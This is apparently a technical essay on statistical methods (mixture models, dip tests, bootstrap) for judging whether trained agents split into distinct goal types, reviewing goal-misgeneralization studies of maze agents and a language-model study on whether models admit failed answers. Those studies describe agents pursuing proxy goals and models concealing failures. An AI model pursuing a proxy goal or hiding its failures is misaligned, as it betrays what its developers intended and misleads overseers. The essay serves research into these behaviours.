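The same thing happens with real data. SAS's *The FMM Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics package, analyzes an experiment on 81 litters of mice whose mothers had received a drug, another chemical, both or neither. The outcome was whether each fetus showed ossification (bone formation). A model with one probability per treatment has an AIC of 409.8, the beta-binomial has 316.6, and a mixture of two kinds of litter has 315.1. The mixture is built to have the same mean and variance as the beta-binomial, so an overdispersion test can't tell them apart. The two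 kinds of litter would differ by 0.58 in their chance of ossification, yet the mixture's AIC is only 1.5 lower than that of the beta-binomial, which assumes a smooth curve instead of two groups. Letting the similarity within litters depend on the treatment improved the mixture's AIC much more, to 303.8.

The ordinary likelihood-ratio test is not valid for comparing the beta-binomial with the two-group model, because neither is a special case of the other. The test doubles the gain in log-likelihood from the larger model and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. This is valid only if the smaller model is a special case of the larger one and the data could determine all of the larger model's parameters even when the smaller model is true.

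A single common probability is a special case of the two-group model, but the second condition fails. The predictions don't depend on the share s when h equals l, or on h when s is zero. The likelihood is therefore constant along lines of parameter values, and the gain no longer follows the standard distribution.

A parametric bootstrap uses simulation in place of the missing theory. The analyst fits the beta-binomial, uses it to generate a thousand artificial tables of ten agents with ten tests each, and fits both models to every table. If the two-group model's lead is at least as large as the observed 0.41 in many of these tables, graded preferences can easily explain that lead. Repeating the exercise with tables generated from the fitted two-group model is also worthwhile, since the data may be compatible with both models.

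The analyst can also use held-out likelihood, which means fitting both models to some of the agents and comparing the probabilities they give to the results of the others. The held-out part must consist of whole agents, because holding back a few tests from every agent would instead show how well an agent's results on some tests predict its results on others.

A rough calculation suggests that 40 agents are usually enough for such a comparison to be convincing. Suppose the two groups fitted above are real, at 0.818 and 0.182, and each agent takes ten tests. Each agent then adds an average of 0.15 to the two-group model's lead over the best beta-binomial, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten agents, the expected lead is 1.5, give or take 1.6, so the wrong model will often come out ahead. With 40 agents, it is about 6, give or take 3.

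Even if two groups clearly fit better than a beta distribution, another graded distribution might fit just as well as two groups. A good fit for the beta-binomial is also weak evidence. In *On a likelihood-based goodness-of-fit test of the beta-binomial model*, Garren, Smith and colleagues (2000) found that some severely different distributions pass a published test of the model's fit.

Fitting a distribution without assuming its shape does not solve the problem either. Vinayak and colleagues point out that many distributions can tie for the best fit to the same results. One of the best fits always consists of a few isolated points, even if the true distribution is smooth, so separate clumps in such a fit do not prove that the agents form separate groups.

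### The dip test

The dip test's null hypothesis is that the distribution has a single peak, whatever its exact shape, so the test doesn't require a choice between particular models. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of values at or below each point. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) defines the dip as the largest vertical gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. A large dip means that no single-peaked distribution fits the sample closely.

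With n values, the dip lies between 1/(2n) and 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when half of the values sit at one point and half at another (Mächler, *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*). The p-value is the share of samples from a uniform distribution that have a dip at least as large as the observed one. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because it is flat, and so only just single-peaked, and tends to produce larger dips than distributions with a clear hump. This makes the test cautious, because if agents cluster around one value, false alarms are much rarer than the nominal 5%.

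One standard example is a set of quality ratings for the faculty of 63 statistics departments. The dip is 0.060 and the p-value is 0.087, so Mächler concludes there is not enough evidence against a single peak.

The cutoff shrinks as the sample grows. In simulated samples of 100 values published by the R Project (2024), 5% of dips were above 0.051. Dips shrink in proportion to 1/√n in large samples, so the cutoff is roughly 0.51/√n. Exact work relies on tables, which cover only certain sample sizes (Bauer, Leiber and colleagues, *Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire*, 2023). According to MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012), the best-known table rests on about a million simulated samples for each size, and a listed p-value of 0.05 is accurate to within about 0.0004.

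The ten invented agents have a dip statistic of 0.125, which is below the cutoff of about 0.16 for ten values. The dip test therefore doesn't rule out a single peak, even though four agents succeeded at most twice and four succeeded at least eight times.

### Few tests create false peaks

The cutoffs assume that values can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, but an agent's success rate over t tests can take only t + 1 values. With one test per agent, every rate is 0 or 1, so a hundred identical agents with even odds of success would produce a dip close to 0.25 and appear perfectly divided into two groups.

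The problem persists longer than one might expect. Under the definition in MIT lecture notes, a single-peaked distribution can have a lump of probability at its peak but must be continuous everywhere else. It can therefore match the jump at one observed rate, but at any other rate it must differ from the observed distribution by at least half the jump. This makes the dip at least half the second-largest share of agents with exactly the same rate.

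If identical agents with even odds take ten tests each, about 25% will succeed five times, 21% four times and 21% six times. The dip is then at least 0.10, which exceeds the cutoff once there are about 25 agents. This is a false alarm, since the agents are identical. With 100 tests each, it happens at about 170 agents. Adding agents makes the problem worse because it lowers the cutoff without shrinking the jumps in the distribution of scores.

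The analyst can fix this by replacing each count x with a random number between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5 before running the test. If the choice probabilities have a single peak, so do the counts, and spreading them out preserves the peak while removing the jumps. Because the result depends on the random numbers, it is best to repeat the procedure several times. Alternatively, the analyst can simulate the null distribution with the actual number of tests, t. If the choice probabilities follow a flat distribution, for example, all t + 1 possible counts are equally likely.

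### How many agents a dip test needs

Running too few tests per agent can also hide real groups, because chance spreads out the observed rates. Suppose that half the agents have a choice probability of 0.3 and half 0.7. With five tests each, the standard deviation of the rates within a group is about 0.2, so the groups' centers are only two standard deviations apart. Two equally large, normally distributed groups at that distance merge into a single peak, and a dip test could not detect them however many agents were tested. More tests per agent reduce the spread within each group, so that two peaks appear.

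The following table gives the dip of the whole population, without sampling error, and the number of agents, n, at which the cutoff of 0.51/√n equals that dip. Both figures are for groups whose rates are normally distributed.

| Tests per agent | Distance between groups | Dip of the population | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 standard deviations | 0 | No number is enough |
| 12 | 3 | 0.017 | about 950 |
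| 21 | 4 | 0.046 | about 120 |
| 47 | 6 | 0.093 | about 30 |

These figures are rough and probably too high, especially for groups that are close together, because sampling error tends to increase the dip. A published example also suggests that such groups are hard to detect. In *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, the manual for the standard software, Maechler and Ringach (2025) generate two groups of 50 values, three standard deviations apart, and comment that the result is mostly not significant.

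Running 47 tests per agent instead of 12 cuts the estimated number of agents needed from about 950 to 30 and the total number of episodes from about 11,000 to 1,400. More tests stop helping once each agent's rate is measured precisely, because they cannot remove any real variation within the groups.

A small group is much harder to find. If a share q of the agents always run to the end of the level and the rest always take the coin, the dip is q/2. When the groups are equal, the dip is 0.25, and four agents can be enough to reach the cutoff. When only one agent in 20 runs to the end, the dip is 0.025, and reaching the cutoff takes about 400 agents. Looking at the individual results would reveal the unusual agents much sooner.

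### Bimodal collapse in three to six runs

Researchers rarely train that many copies of a network. *Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque, 2026) reports "bimodal collapse" from three to six runs per condition. The paper compares ordinary training of a small language model with several kinds of knowledge distillation, in which the small model learns partly by imitating a large one. Each trained model answered the same 111 test questions, reading a request, mostly about healthcare, and picking the right software function from two to four candidates. The experiment measured accuracy, not goals, but here too it is difficult to judge the shape of a distribution from a few seeds.

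Six runs of ordinary training had accuracies between 76% and 87%. The five runs of standard distillation scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. Sumit and colleagues call a run collapsed if it scores below 55%, and three of the seven kinds of distillation had at least one collapsed run.

There is no doubt that the five distilled models differ. Calculated from their scores, X² is 87, against a 5% cutoff of 9.5. The six ordinary runs have an X² of 9.0, below the cutoff of 11.1, so their spread could be due to the limited number of test questions. (Using the same questions for every model tends to make the scores more alike, so real differences could be hidden.)

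The evidence for two peaks is much weaker. The five distilled scores have a dip of 0.117, barely above the minimum of 0.1 for five runs. A distribution with one peak near 80% and a long tail below it would fit them well. The 62.2% run is also hard to place in either of two groups. It is above the 55% line, but closer to the better collapsed run (48.7%) than to the next score above it (81.1%). Another kind of distillation gave four scores between 77% and 86% and one of 52.3%, but a single low run cannot show a second peak. A third kind had only three runs, and Maechler and Ringach note that no dip test is possible with three.

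That third condition nevertheless has the best evidence of a distinct kind of failure. Two runs scored 86.5% and 83.8%, and the other got one question right out of 111. Sumit and colleagues read the failed model's answers and found that it usually gave its reasoning, then stopped on a single Chinese character meaning "cut" before naming a function. In 107 of its 110 errors, it named no function. The collapsed models in the other conditions named functions, but the wrong ones. Inspecting what a model does can reveal a separate kind of behavior from one run, while scores alone would require dozens of runs.

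Sumit and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds is "a low bar" and that their data do not establish how often collapse happens. Standard distillation collapsed in two of five runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Neither of the two methods they recommend collapsed in four runs, but that is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. If a recommended method had the same collapse rate as standard distillation, and two of their nine combined runs collapsed, both collapses would be in standard distillation runs 28% of the time.

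Another kind of distillation did not collapse in any of four runs. The paper estimates that if between a fifth and a third of runs collapse, there is a 30–50% chance that all four would succeed by luck. The correct range is 20–41%, which is still far too high to treat four good runs as a sign of safety.

### Two peaks without two kinds of goal

Suppose a study has enough agents and tests to establish that the choice probabilities have two peaks. The agents may still not be of two kinds. Let each agent have a preference score z, positive if it leans toward the intended goal and negative if it leans toward the proxy. The logistic function turns the score into a choice probability:

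p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Networks that choose between two options commonly work like this, with z as the difference between the outputs for the two options. Suppose also that scores across seeds follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. Their distribution then has one peak, at indifference, and nothing divides the agents into groups.

The density of p is the density of z divided by p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with z. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

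−z²/(2v) − ln p − ln(1 − p).

As z increases, ln p changes at the rate 1 − p and ln(1 − p) at the rate −p. The slope of the whole expression with respect to z is therefore

−z/v + 2p − 1, or equivalently −z/v + tanh(z/2).

At z = 0, where p is one half, the slope is zero. Close to that point tanh(z/2) is about z/2, so the slope is about (1/2 − 1/v)·z. If v is greater than 2, the density rises on both sides of the center, which is therefore a valley. It must eventually fall again because tanh(z/2) never exceeds 1 while z/v keeps growing, so there is one peak on each side. If v is 2 or less, tanh(z/2) is smaller than z/v for every positive z, and the density falls all the way from the center. The distribution thus has two peaks exactly when the variance of the scores exceeds 2. (If the mean is not zero, it takes a larger variance.)

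With a variance of 4, the density peaks at choice probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.98, where it is nearly twice as high as in the middle. A third of the agents still have choice probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. The logistic function creates the peaks by compressing the scores at each extreme into a narrow range of probabilities.

Whether the peaks appear can depend on the temperature, a number by which many programs divide the scores before drawing a choice. If the scores have a variance of 1, the choice probabilities have one peak at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the divided scores have a variance of 4, and the same agents show two peaks. At temperature zero, each agent always takes the option it leans toward, so all choice probabilities are 0 or 1, and an evaluator will see what look like fixed preferences even if the agents lean only slightly.

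Measuring the score directly avoids this problem. For a language model that picks one of two answers, z is the logarithm of the first answer's probability minus that of the second. A researcher can often read both probabilities from the model's output without sampling, and this gives as much information about that question as an unlimited number of tests. The score also separates agents that look alike in tests. Choice probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 correspond to scores of 4.6 and 9.2, but an agent with either probability is very likely to pass ten tests out of ten.

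A dip test on the scores can then show whether they had two peaks before the logistic function converted them to probabilities. If the scores have only one peak, the preference is graded, even if most agents behave consistently. A gap containing no agents is better evidence of separate groups than two peaks are, because the conversion can create or remove peaks but cannot move agents into the gap.

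Game-playing agents are harder to measure this way because they reach a goal through many moves. A researcher can compare the probabilities of the two moves at a fork where the paths to the goals separate, but an agent's score may differ from one fork to the next.

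## Maze agents retrained from many seeds

The largest published set of results for individual agents is in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained about 1,000 agents in a maze game and ran them for more than ten million episodes. Agents in the same training condition differed only in seed. Each agent took 1,000 tests per comparison, so its observed choice rate is close to its true choice probability.

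### The yellow line

The study began with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. In testing, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match either the color or the shape of its training goal, but not both. The agent took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding episodes in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. If the designers wanted an agent that finds lines, this agent had learned a proxy goal.

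Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed a flaw in this test. The game draws each level at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, each square is then only two or three pixels across, and a thin diagonal line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible in about half and the gem in about 20%.

An agent with no preference would therefore reach the gem 65% of the time if it went to the only visible object and picked at random when both or neither were visible. An agent that always went for a visible gem would reach it 80–90% of the time, depending on how often both objects vanished together. The 89% still points to a strong preference for the gem, but it comes from far fewer than 102 real choices. The objects' colors were also flawed, since the gem and the training line were slightly different yellows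 and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

### A maze cheap enough to repeat

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the lines and gems in pure colors and used only 5 × 5 mazes, in which both shapes stay visible after shrinking. They also removed dead ends, so that an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The episode now ended when the agent reached either object. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained this way again preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

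They then repeated the training with many seeds. Each seed determined the network's starting weights and its training levels. All agents played the same 1,000 test levels, none of which had appeared in training.

| Training goal | Background | Agents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 | Most prefer a yellow gem to a red line, but they split between the gem and a green line |
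| Yellow line | Black | 100 | Roughly even split between a red and a green line |
| Yellow line | Gray | 100 | Red and green lines fare alike against the gem, but more agents lose competence |
| Red line | Black | 100 | Roughly even split between a yellow line and a red gem |
| Red line | Gray | 100 | More agents lose competence |
| White line | Black | 512 | A handful of agents with preferences that no other agent shares |

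For each agent, Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded how often it reached one object before the other and how many steps it took on average. A trained agent typically needs 4 steps, while one that moves at random needs 96. An agent that splits its choices evenly and still finishes in 4 steps is not just wandering into objects. (The average can mislead if an agent plays most levels well and gets stuck in the others, but this was rare.)

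### A full preference reads as 80%

A competent agent sometimes steps on the wrong object because it is in the way. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object before reaching the line about 20% of the time, so they treat reaching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

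If an agent heads for the line in a share s of levels and for the gem in the rest, and accidents happen equally often either way, it will reach the line first with probability

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s.

The observed rates thus run from 20% to 80%, and any difference between agents shrinks to 0.6 of its real size. If half the agents always head for the line and half always head for the gem, the variance of the observed choice probabilities will be 0.09 instead of 0.25. Two tests of the same agent on different levels would give the same result only 68% of the time, even though no agent changes its goal. Two groups fitted to such data should be near 20% and 80%. An analyst who looks for agents at 0% and 100% will wrongly conclude that no agent has a fixed preference.

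The 20% is only an estimate from one agent. Other agents may take different routes, and a visible object can affect an agent in ways that an invisible one does not. Some agents trained on a red line chose it over a green or blue line more than 80% of the time, which suggests they steered around the other object.

### Red, green and blue

In the first set of 100 agents, trained on a textured background, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but still played competently. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups remained competent. With a blue line, some agents lost their competence.

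A preference for color over shape can't explain why the line's color matters so much, since red, green and blue all differ from yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives an image, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so a yellow line on a black background looks the same in the red grid as in the green. A network that finds the line through red earns the same reward as one that finds it through green, and the seed can determine which grid a network uses.

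In the tests, an agent that relies on green cannot detect a red line on a black background, so it takes the yellow gem. If the line is green, the agent can detect both objects, and it goes to the line, which looks just like its training goal. An agent that relies on red does the opposite, going to the red line but missing the green one and taking the gem. To an observer who thinks in terms of color and shape, the agent that relies on green seems to choose by color in one test and by shape in the other, though the agent is the same in both.

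However, the channel alone does not fully explain a preference for the green line. A network that had learned only to approach anything bright in the green grid would approach the yellow gem and the green line equally often. An agent that reliably takes the green line must also respond to the shape of the bright patch.

The textured backgrounds probably explain why red and green lines gave such different results in the first 100 agents. The backgrounds' colors are spread unevenly over the three color channels, which makes an object easier to detect in some channels than in others. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on a plain black background, the results for red and green lines became much more alike, and the difference disappeared on a gray background.

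They also gave the black-background agents a direct choice between a red and a green line. About as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they had learned to use both channels. Agents that preferred the red line played somewhat worse in this test, while those that preferred the green line did not. The colors of the walls or the mouse may explain this difference.

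### How much the channel explains

If the channel determines the choice, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to the two preferences of the 100 agents and got an R² of 0.56, so one preference accounts for 56% of the variance in the other. They had expected a closer relationship and suspected that another factor was involved.

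Measurement error cannot explain the 44% of the variance that the fit leaves out. With 1,000 tests, chance adds at most 0.00025 to the variance of the observed rates, which is 2.5% of the total even if the agents' rates have a standard deviation of only 10 percentage points. But color could account for much of the gap. Suppose an agent gives an object r points if it contains red and g points if it contains green. Its choice between a red and a green line then depends on r − g. Its choice between a yellow gem and a red line depends on g alone, because both objects contain red. If r and g vary independently and by the same amount from seed to seed, r − g and g have a correlation of 0.71, which gives an R² of 0.5. Agents that differ only in how much they use each color channel would therefore produce about the observed fit of 0.56.

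At least one agent needs a further explanation. Agent-8894 (the number is its seed) prefers a green line to a red one, so it should rely on green and take the yellow gem over the red line, but it takes the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to detect the shape and likes green, though less than it likes lines. In the points scheme, this agent's bonus for lines is larger than its g.

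A more serious puzzle came from 100 agents trained to find a red line on a black background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization, because a red line appears in only one channel, which left the agents no arbitrary choice between channels. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. The researchers write that they cannot explain this.

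Under the points scheme, training on red lines rewards a high r but doesn't fix the value of g, because no object in training contains green. g may be positive in some agents and negative in others, depending on the starting weights and on what the network learns from the rest of the picture. The yellow line and the red gem both contain red, so the choice between them depends on g plus any bonus for lines. If that bonus is small, we would expect a roughly even split.

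Some evidence supports negative values of g. Some agents seemed to steer around green and blue lines, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that these colors look like walls to them. If so, the agents that avoid green lines most should be the ones that choose the red gem over the yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the same 100 agents on both, but they don't report whether the two behaviors are related.

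### Could every agent have the same odds?

These data rule out the idea that all agents choose by chance with the same odds. If every agent chose each option with probability one half, their observed rates over 1,000 levels would have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of 100 agents would typically be at about 54% and 46%. An agent with a full preference, at 80%, is 19 standard deviations from 50%. That agent alone would add 360 to Cochran's X², well above the cutoff of 123 for 100 agents. When the choice is between the yellow gem and the green line, many agents clearly prefer the gem and many others clearly prefer the line.

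The test with the red line leads to the same conclusion, although the agents there mostly agree. Suppose that 90 of them take the gem 80% of the time and ten take it 50% of the time, which averages to 77%. If every agent had the same 77% probability of taking the gem, their rates would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the ten agents at 50% would be about 20 standard deviations below the average.

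Differences between test levels cannot produce this spread either, because all agents took the same ones.

The regression is separate evidence that the agents differ. Its R² of 0.56 corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between an agent's preferences in two different tests. If every agent had the same odds as the others in each test, their rates would differ only by chance, and the correlation would be zero, give or take 0.1. The differences between agents therefore carry over from one pair of objects to another.

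### Two groups or a continuum

It is less clear whether the agents fall into separate groups. If there were only two kinds, one always heading for the line and the other always for the gem, the rates would cluster near 20% and 80%, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The agents near 50% would be more than 20 standard deviations from either cluster. Two groups with fixed goals also cannot describe the test with red and green lines, because many agents had no strong preference between the two colors. There may be a third group in the middle, or the agents may vary continuously.

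Ramanauskas and Şimşek present the rates as scatter plots and report neither a dip test nor a mixture fit. Their data would suit both, because with 1,000 tests per agent, the rates have too little noise to create false peaks or hide important real ones. Converting the rates to preference scores first would also guard against peaks created by the logistic function. The analyst would have to subtract the 20% for accidents from each rate and divide by 0.6 before taking log-odds, but the log-odds are undefined for agents that steer around the other object and score above 80%.

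*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) applies such an analysis to a different kind of agent, one that operates a computer by clicking on the screen. It reports ten training runs meant to correct the agent's behavior. In the hardest case, the success rates had two peaks, one near 9% with 40% of the runs and one near 80% with the rest. The dip test gave p = 0.07, which the paper treats as a rejection of a single peak, although it misses the usual 5% threshold. With only five runs, the same test gave p = 0.38. A two-group mixture did better than the alternative by 13 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which is like the AIC but penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

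Testing a trained agent again added no variation in that study, so testing didn't cause the differences between runs. But the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation. Most of it either came from the batch of training data or was explained by neither the batch nor the seed. In the maze study, the seed also chooses the training levels, so a split between agents might be due more to the levels they saw than to their starting weights.

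### Agents near one half

The original question remains open for the competent agents near 50%. Their choices may split evenly because each agent chooses by chance or because its choice depends on context. Using both color channels would explain why such an agent favors neither object overall, but not how it chooses in a particular maze.

An agent that went to the nearest object would fit the data well. In mazes with two randomly placed objects, it would choose each one about half the time, even though its choices weren't random. It would also finish slightly faster than an agent that picked a goal by chance, but the difference would be a step or two, which is too small to see on scatter plots that run from 0 to 100 steps.

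If the program always took the network's most probable move, the same level would always end the same way, and the near-even agents must have been reacting to something in the level. If it drew moves at random from the network's probabilities, as training does, the agents could have been reacting to the level or choosing by chance. The paper doesn't specify which method was used in testing or describe any repeated runs of a level. Each comparison used 1,000 levels and 1,000 episodes per agent, which implies one attempt per level.

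An agent's choice of goal may depend on the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger report that agents in a simple environment generally pursue a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between them often seems inexplicable. They suggest that subtle features of the environment decide it. The 1,000 shared levels would allow a first check, since agents that choose almost evenly between goals should take the line in the same mazes if they react to the same features.

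### One agent in 512

A white line appears in all three grids, so agents can learn to find it in more ways. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on white lines against a black background and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. They then used clustering, outlier detection and sorting to look for unusual agents in the results.

Agent-439 was the only competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. As in the original experiment, one object had the color of the training goal and the other had its shape. A yellow line differs from a white one only in lacking blue. The agents did use blue, since only two stood out for having no preference for the white line over a yellow one, but for nearly all of them, the missing blue did not clearly outweigh the matching shape.

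Searching through thousands of results always turns up some extremes by chance. If all the true probabilities were one half, the most extreme of the 5,632 observed rates (512 × 11) would be about 6 points from 50%. Agent-439's strong preference is far outside that range, so it does differ from an indifferent agent.

Chance can explain some of the milder oddities. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which no consistent ranking allows. But the rates were between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the cycle to chance. An indifferent agent has a probability of about 0.0016 of producing a rate as far from even as 45%, so 512 indifferent agents with three comparisons each should produce two or three such rates.

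Other outliers lost their competence in particular situations. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favored purple ones. Agent-9510 struggled when a maze contained two white lines instead of one. Agent-2505, by contrast, was highly competent in every test and never showed a color preference.

One case in 512 is too few to estimate precisely how common such agents are. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a study of 100 agents would have an 82% chance of including none, and a developer who trains a single agent would have no reason to suspect that the preference is possible.

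### Retraining since 2023

Later maze studies used far fewer seeds per recipe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used eight, and Brown and Young used one. Brown and Young found that shape generally influenced their agents' choices more than color, with crosses having the strongest effect and black the weakest. Color had influenced Langosco's agent more than shape. The images may explain the difference. Brown and Young used larger pictures, in which shapes are easier to make out, and their red, green and blue objects each appear in a single channel. A red cross and a blue cross therefore share a shape but no color channel, whereas a yellow gem and a yellow line share two channels. Because Brown and Young trained only one seed per recipe, their results can't show how consistent the preference for shape is within any one recipe.

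The recent study closest in design looked at language models. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles and repeated the training 20 times. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so it did not directly favor admitting a failed attempt or keeping quiet about it. Across the 20 runs, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Each model admitted some failures and not others, so behavior varied within each model as well as between runs.

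Feng and colleagues could also test when the runs diverge, which was not possible in the maze study. They saved one run halfway through and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness in the model's later attempts. In the most extreme of eight such experiments, the ten continuations admitted between 11% and 88% of failures. Large differences in behavior therefore don't require different starting weights. They don't require different seeds either. With the seed fixed, dividing each batch of training data differently changed the rounding errors in the arithmetic, and the rate of admissions ranged from 19% to 85% over six versions.

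Feng and colleagues also directly tested whether behavior varies because training leaves it open. They included the phrase "Thanks for the question" in the training examples without any rule for when to use it. After retraining, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, all 20 runs followed the rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. Training with the yellow line left the choice between red and green open in much the same way, and a few training levels with a red or green decoy that earned no reward might have been enough to settle it.

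## Why one agent pursues different goals in different episodes

The color-and-shape study did not explain why some agents split their choices evenly. The closest study of a single agent that makes mixed choices is about a mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where the cheese used to be.

### One mouse, two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through random mazes from the bottom-left corner to a piece of cheese. The networks differed in where the cheese could appear during training, from the top-right square alone to a region of 15 × 15 squares around it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who later built their own version of this maze, trace the idea to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger.

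*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the 3.5-million-parameter network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. The network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. When the cheese is elsewhere, the same network goes to it in some mazes, but in others it passes the cheese by and heads for the top-right corner.

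These mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the corner usually start out together and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square and no choice to observe. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

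### Three distances

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict each outcome with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a maze's features into a probability. They fitted the model to 80% of the mazes, tested it on the rest, and averaged its accuracy over ten random splits. With three distances as features, it was right 82.4% of the time.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy with this distance alone | Accuracy with the other two |
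|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 76.1% | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach cheese that is farther away or farther from the corner. Distance from the corner matters most. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) show one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it ignores cheese two squares off its path because the cheese is far from the corner.

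Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal is "context-dependent, rather than chosen at random." The claim that the goal depends on context is much better supported than the claim that it isn't chosen at random.

### The objection about correlated distances

In the blog post's regression on four distances, the mouse seemed more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner, although that distance had the opposite effect when used alone. A commenter, Dan Braun, warned that when features are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading. For example, steps to the cheese and straight-line distance to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Mazes in which one is long and the other short are rare, so weight can shift between them with little effect on the regression's predictions.

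Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) responded with a second post, *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*. They started with 11 features, kept the six that each beat the 71.4% baseline alone, and refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the coefficients for the three distances in the table kept their signs. Grietzer and Turner also tried 200 random subsets of the features. The paper reports that none of the three coefficients changed sign in this test, but the post mentions a few sign changes for the distance from cheese to corner.

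The straight-line distance from decision square to cheese is the least certain predictor of the three distances. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the three distances to the networks trained with cheese regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, using about 550 mazes for each network. The other two distances had negative coefficients in all 13 networks, but the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Grietzer and Turner call their evidence for it weak, describe their procedure as "non-rigorous," and attribute the odd fourth coefficient to a statistical artifact.

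The objection casts doubt on which distances matter, but not on whether the outcome is predictable, because accuracy on new mazes doesn't depend on how the regression divides weight among the features. If the mouse had the same odds in every maze, no combination of features could beat 71.4% except by luck, and with about 1,050 test mazes, luck would add only a percentage point or so. The improvement was 11 points, so the maze influences the outcome.

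Another commenter suspected that a small change in training would produce a mouse that always goes to the cheese. Turner replied that even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the 15 × 15 region sometimes goes to the corner. Mini had also retrained networks with the same architecture and seen similar behavior. This suggests that the context dependence is not specific to one seed, though the reply includes no figures.

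### How much could be chance

The maze may determine only how likely the agent is to pursue each goal, with the choice in any one episode left to chance. The regression's wrong predictions, 17.6% of the total, could therefore come from chance or from features that the regression lacks. At least a few come from missing features, since adding two more distances raised the accuracy from 82.4% to 84.5%.

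The regression's accuracy also limits how often two runs in the same maze can end differently by chance. Let p be the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese in a particular maze. Someone who knew p for every maze would always guess the likelier outcome and be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. No regression can do better on average, so this smaller probability averages at most 17.6%, the regression's error rate. Two runs in the same maze end differently with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of 2p(1 − p) is highest when the smaller probability is 17.6% in every maze, so two runs end differently at most 29% of the time on average.

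Two runs in the same maze would end differently 41% of the time if the mouse had the same odds of each outcome in every maze, and never if chance played no part. The published data are compatible with any rate from 0 to 29%. Running the 5,239 mazes a second time would have shown the rate to within about a percentage point.

Poor predictions would not have been evidence of chance either. Imagine an agent that always takes the cheese when it is at most 10 steps from the decision square and never takes it otherwise. If the test levels place the cheese at each distance from 1 to 20 steps equally often, the agent takes it in exactly 50% of episodes, though none of its choices are random. A researcher who recorded only the color of the walls could do no better than guess and might conclude that the agent chooses by chance, but recording the distance would let them predict every choice.

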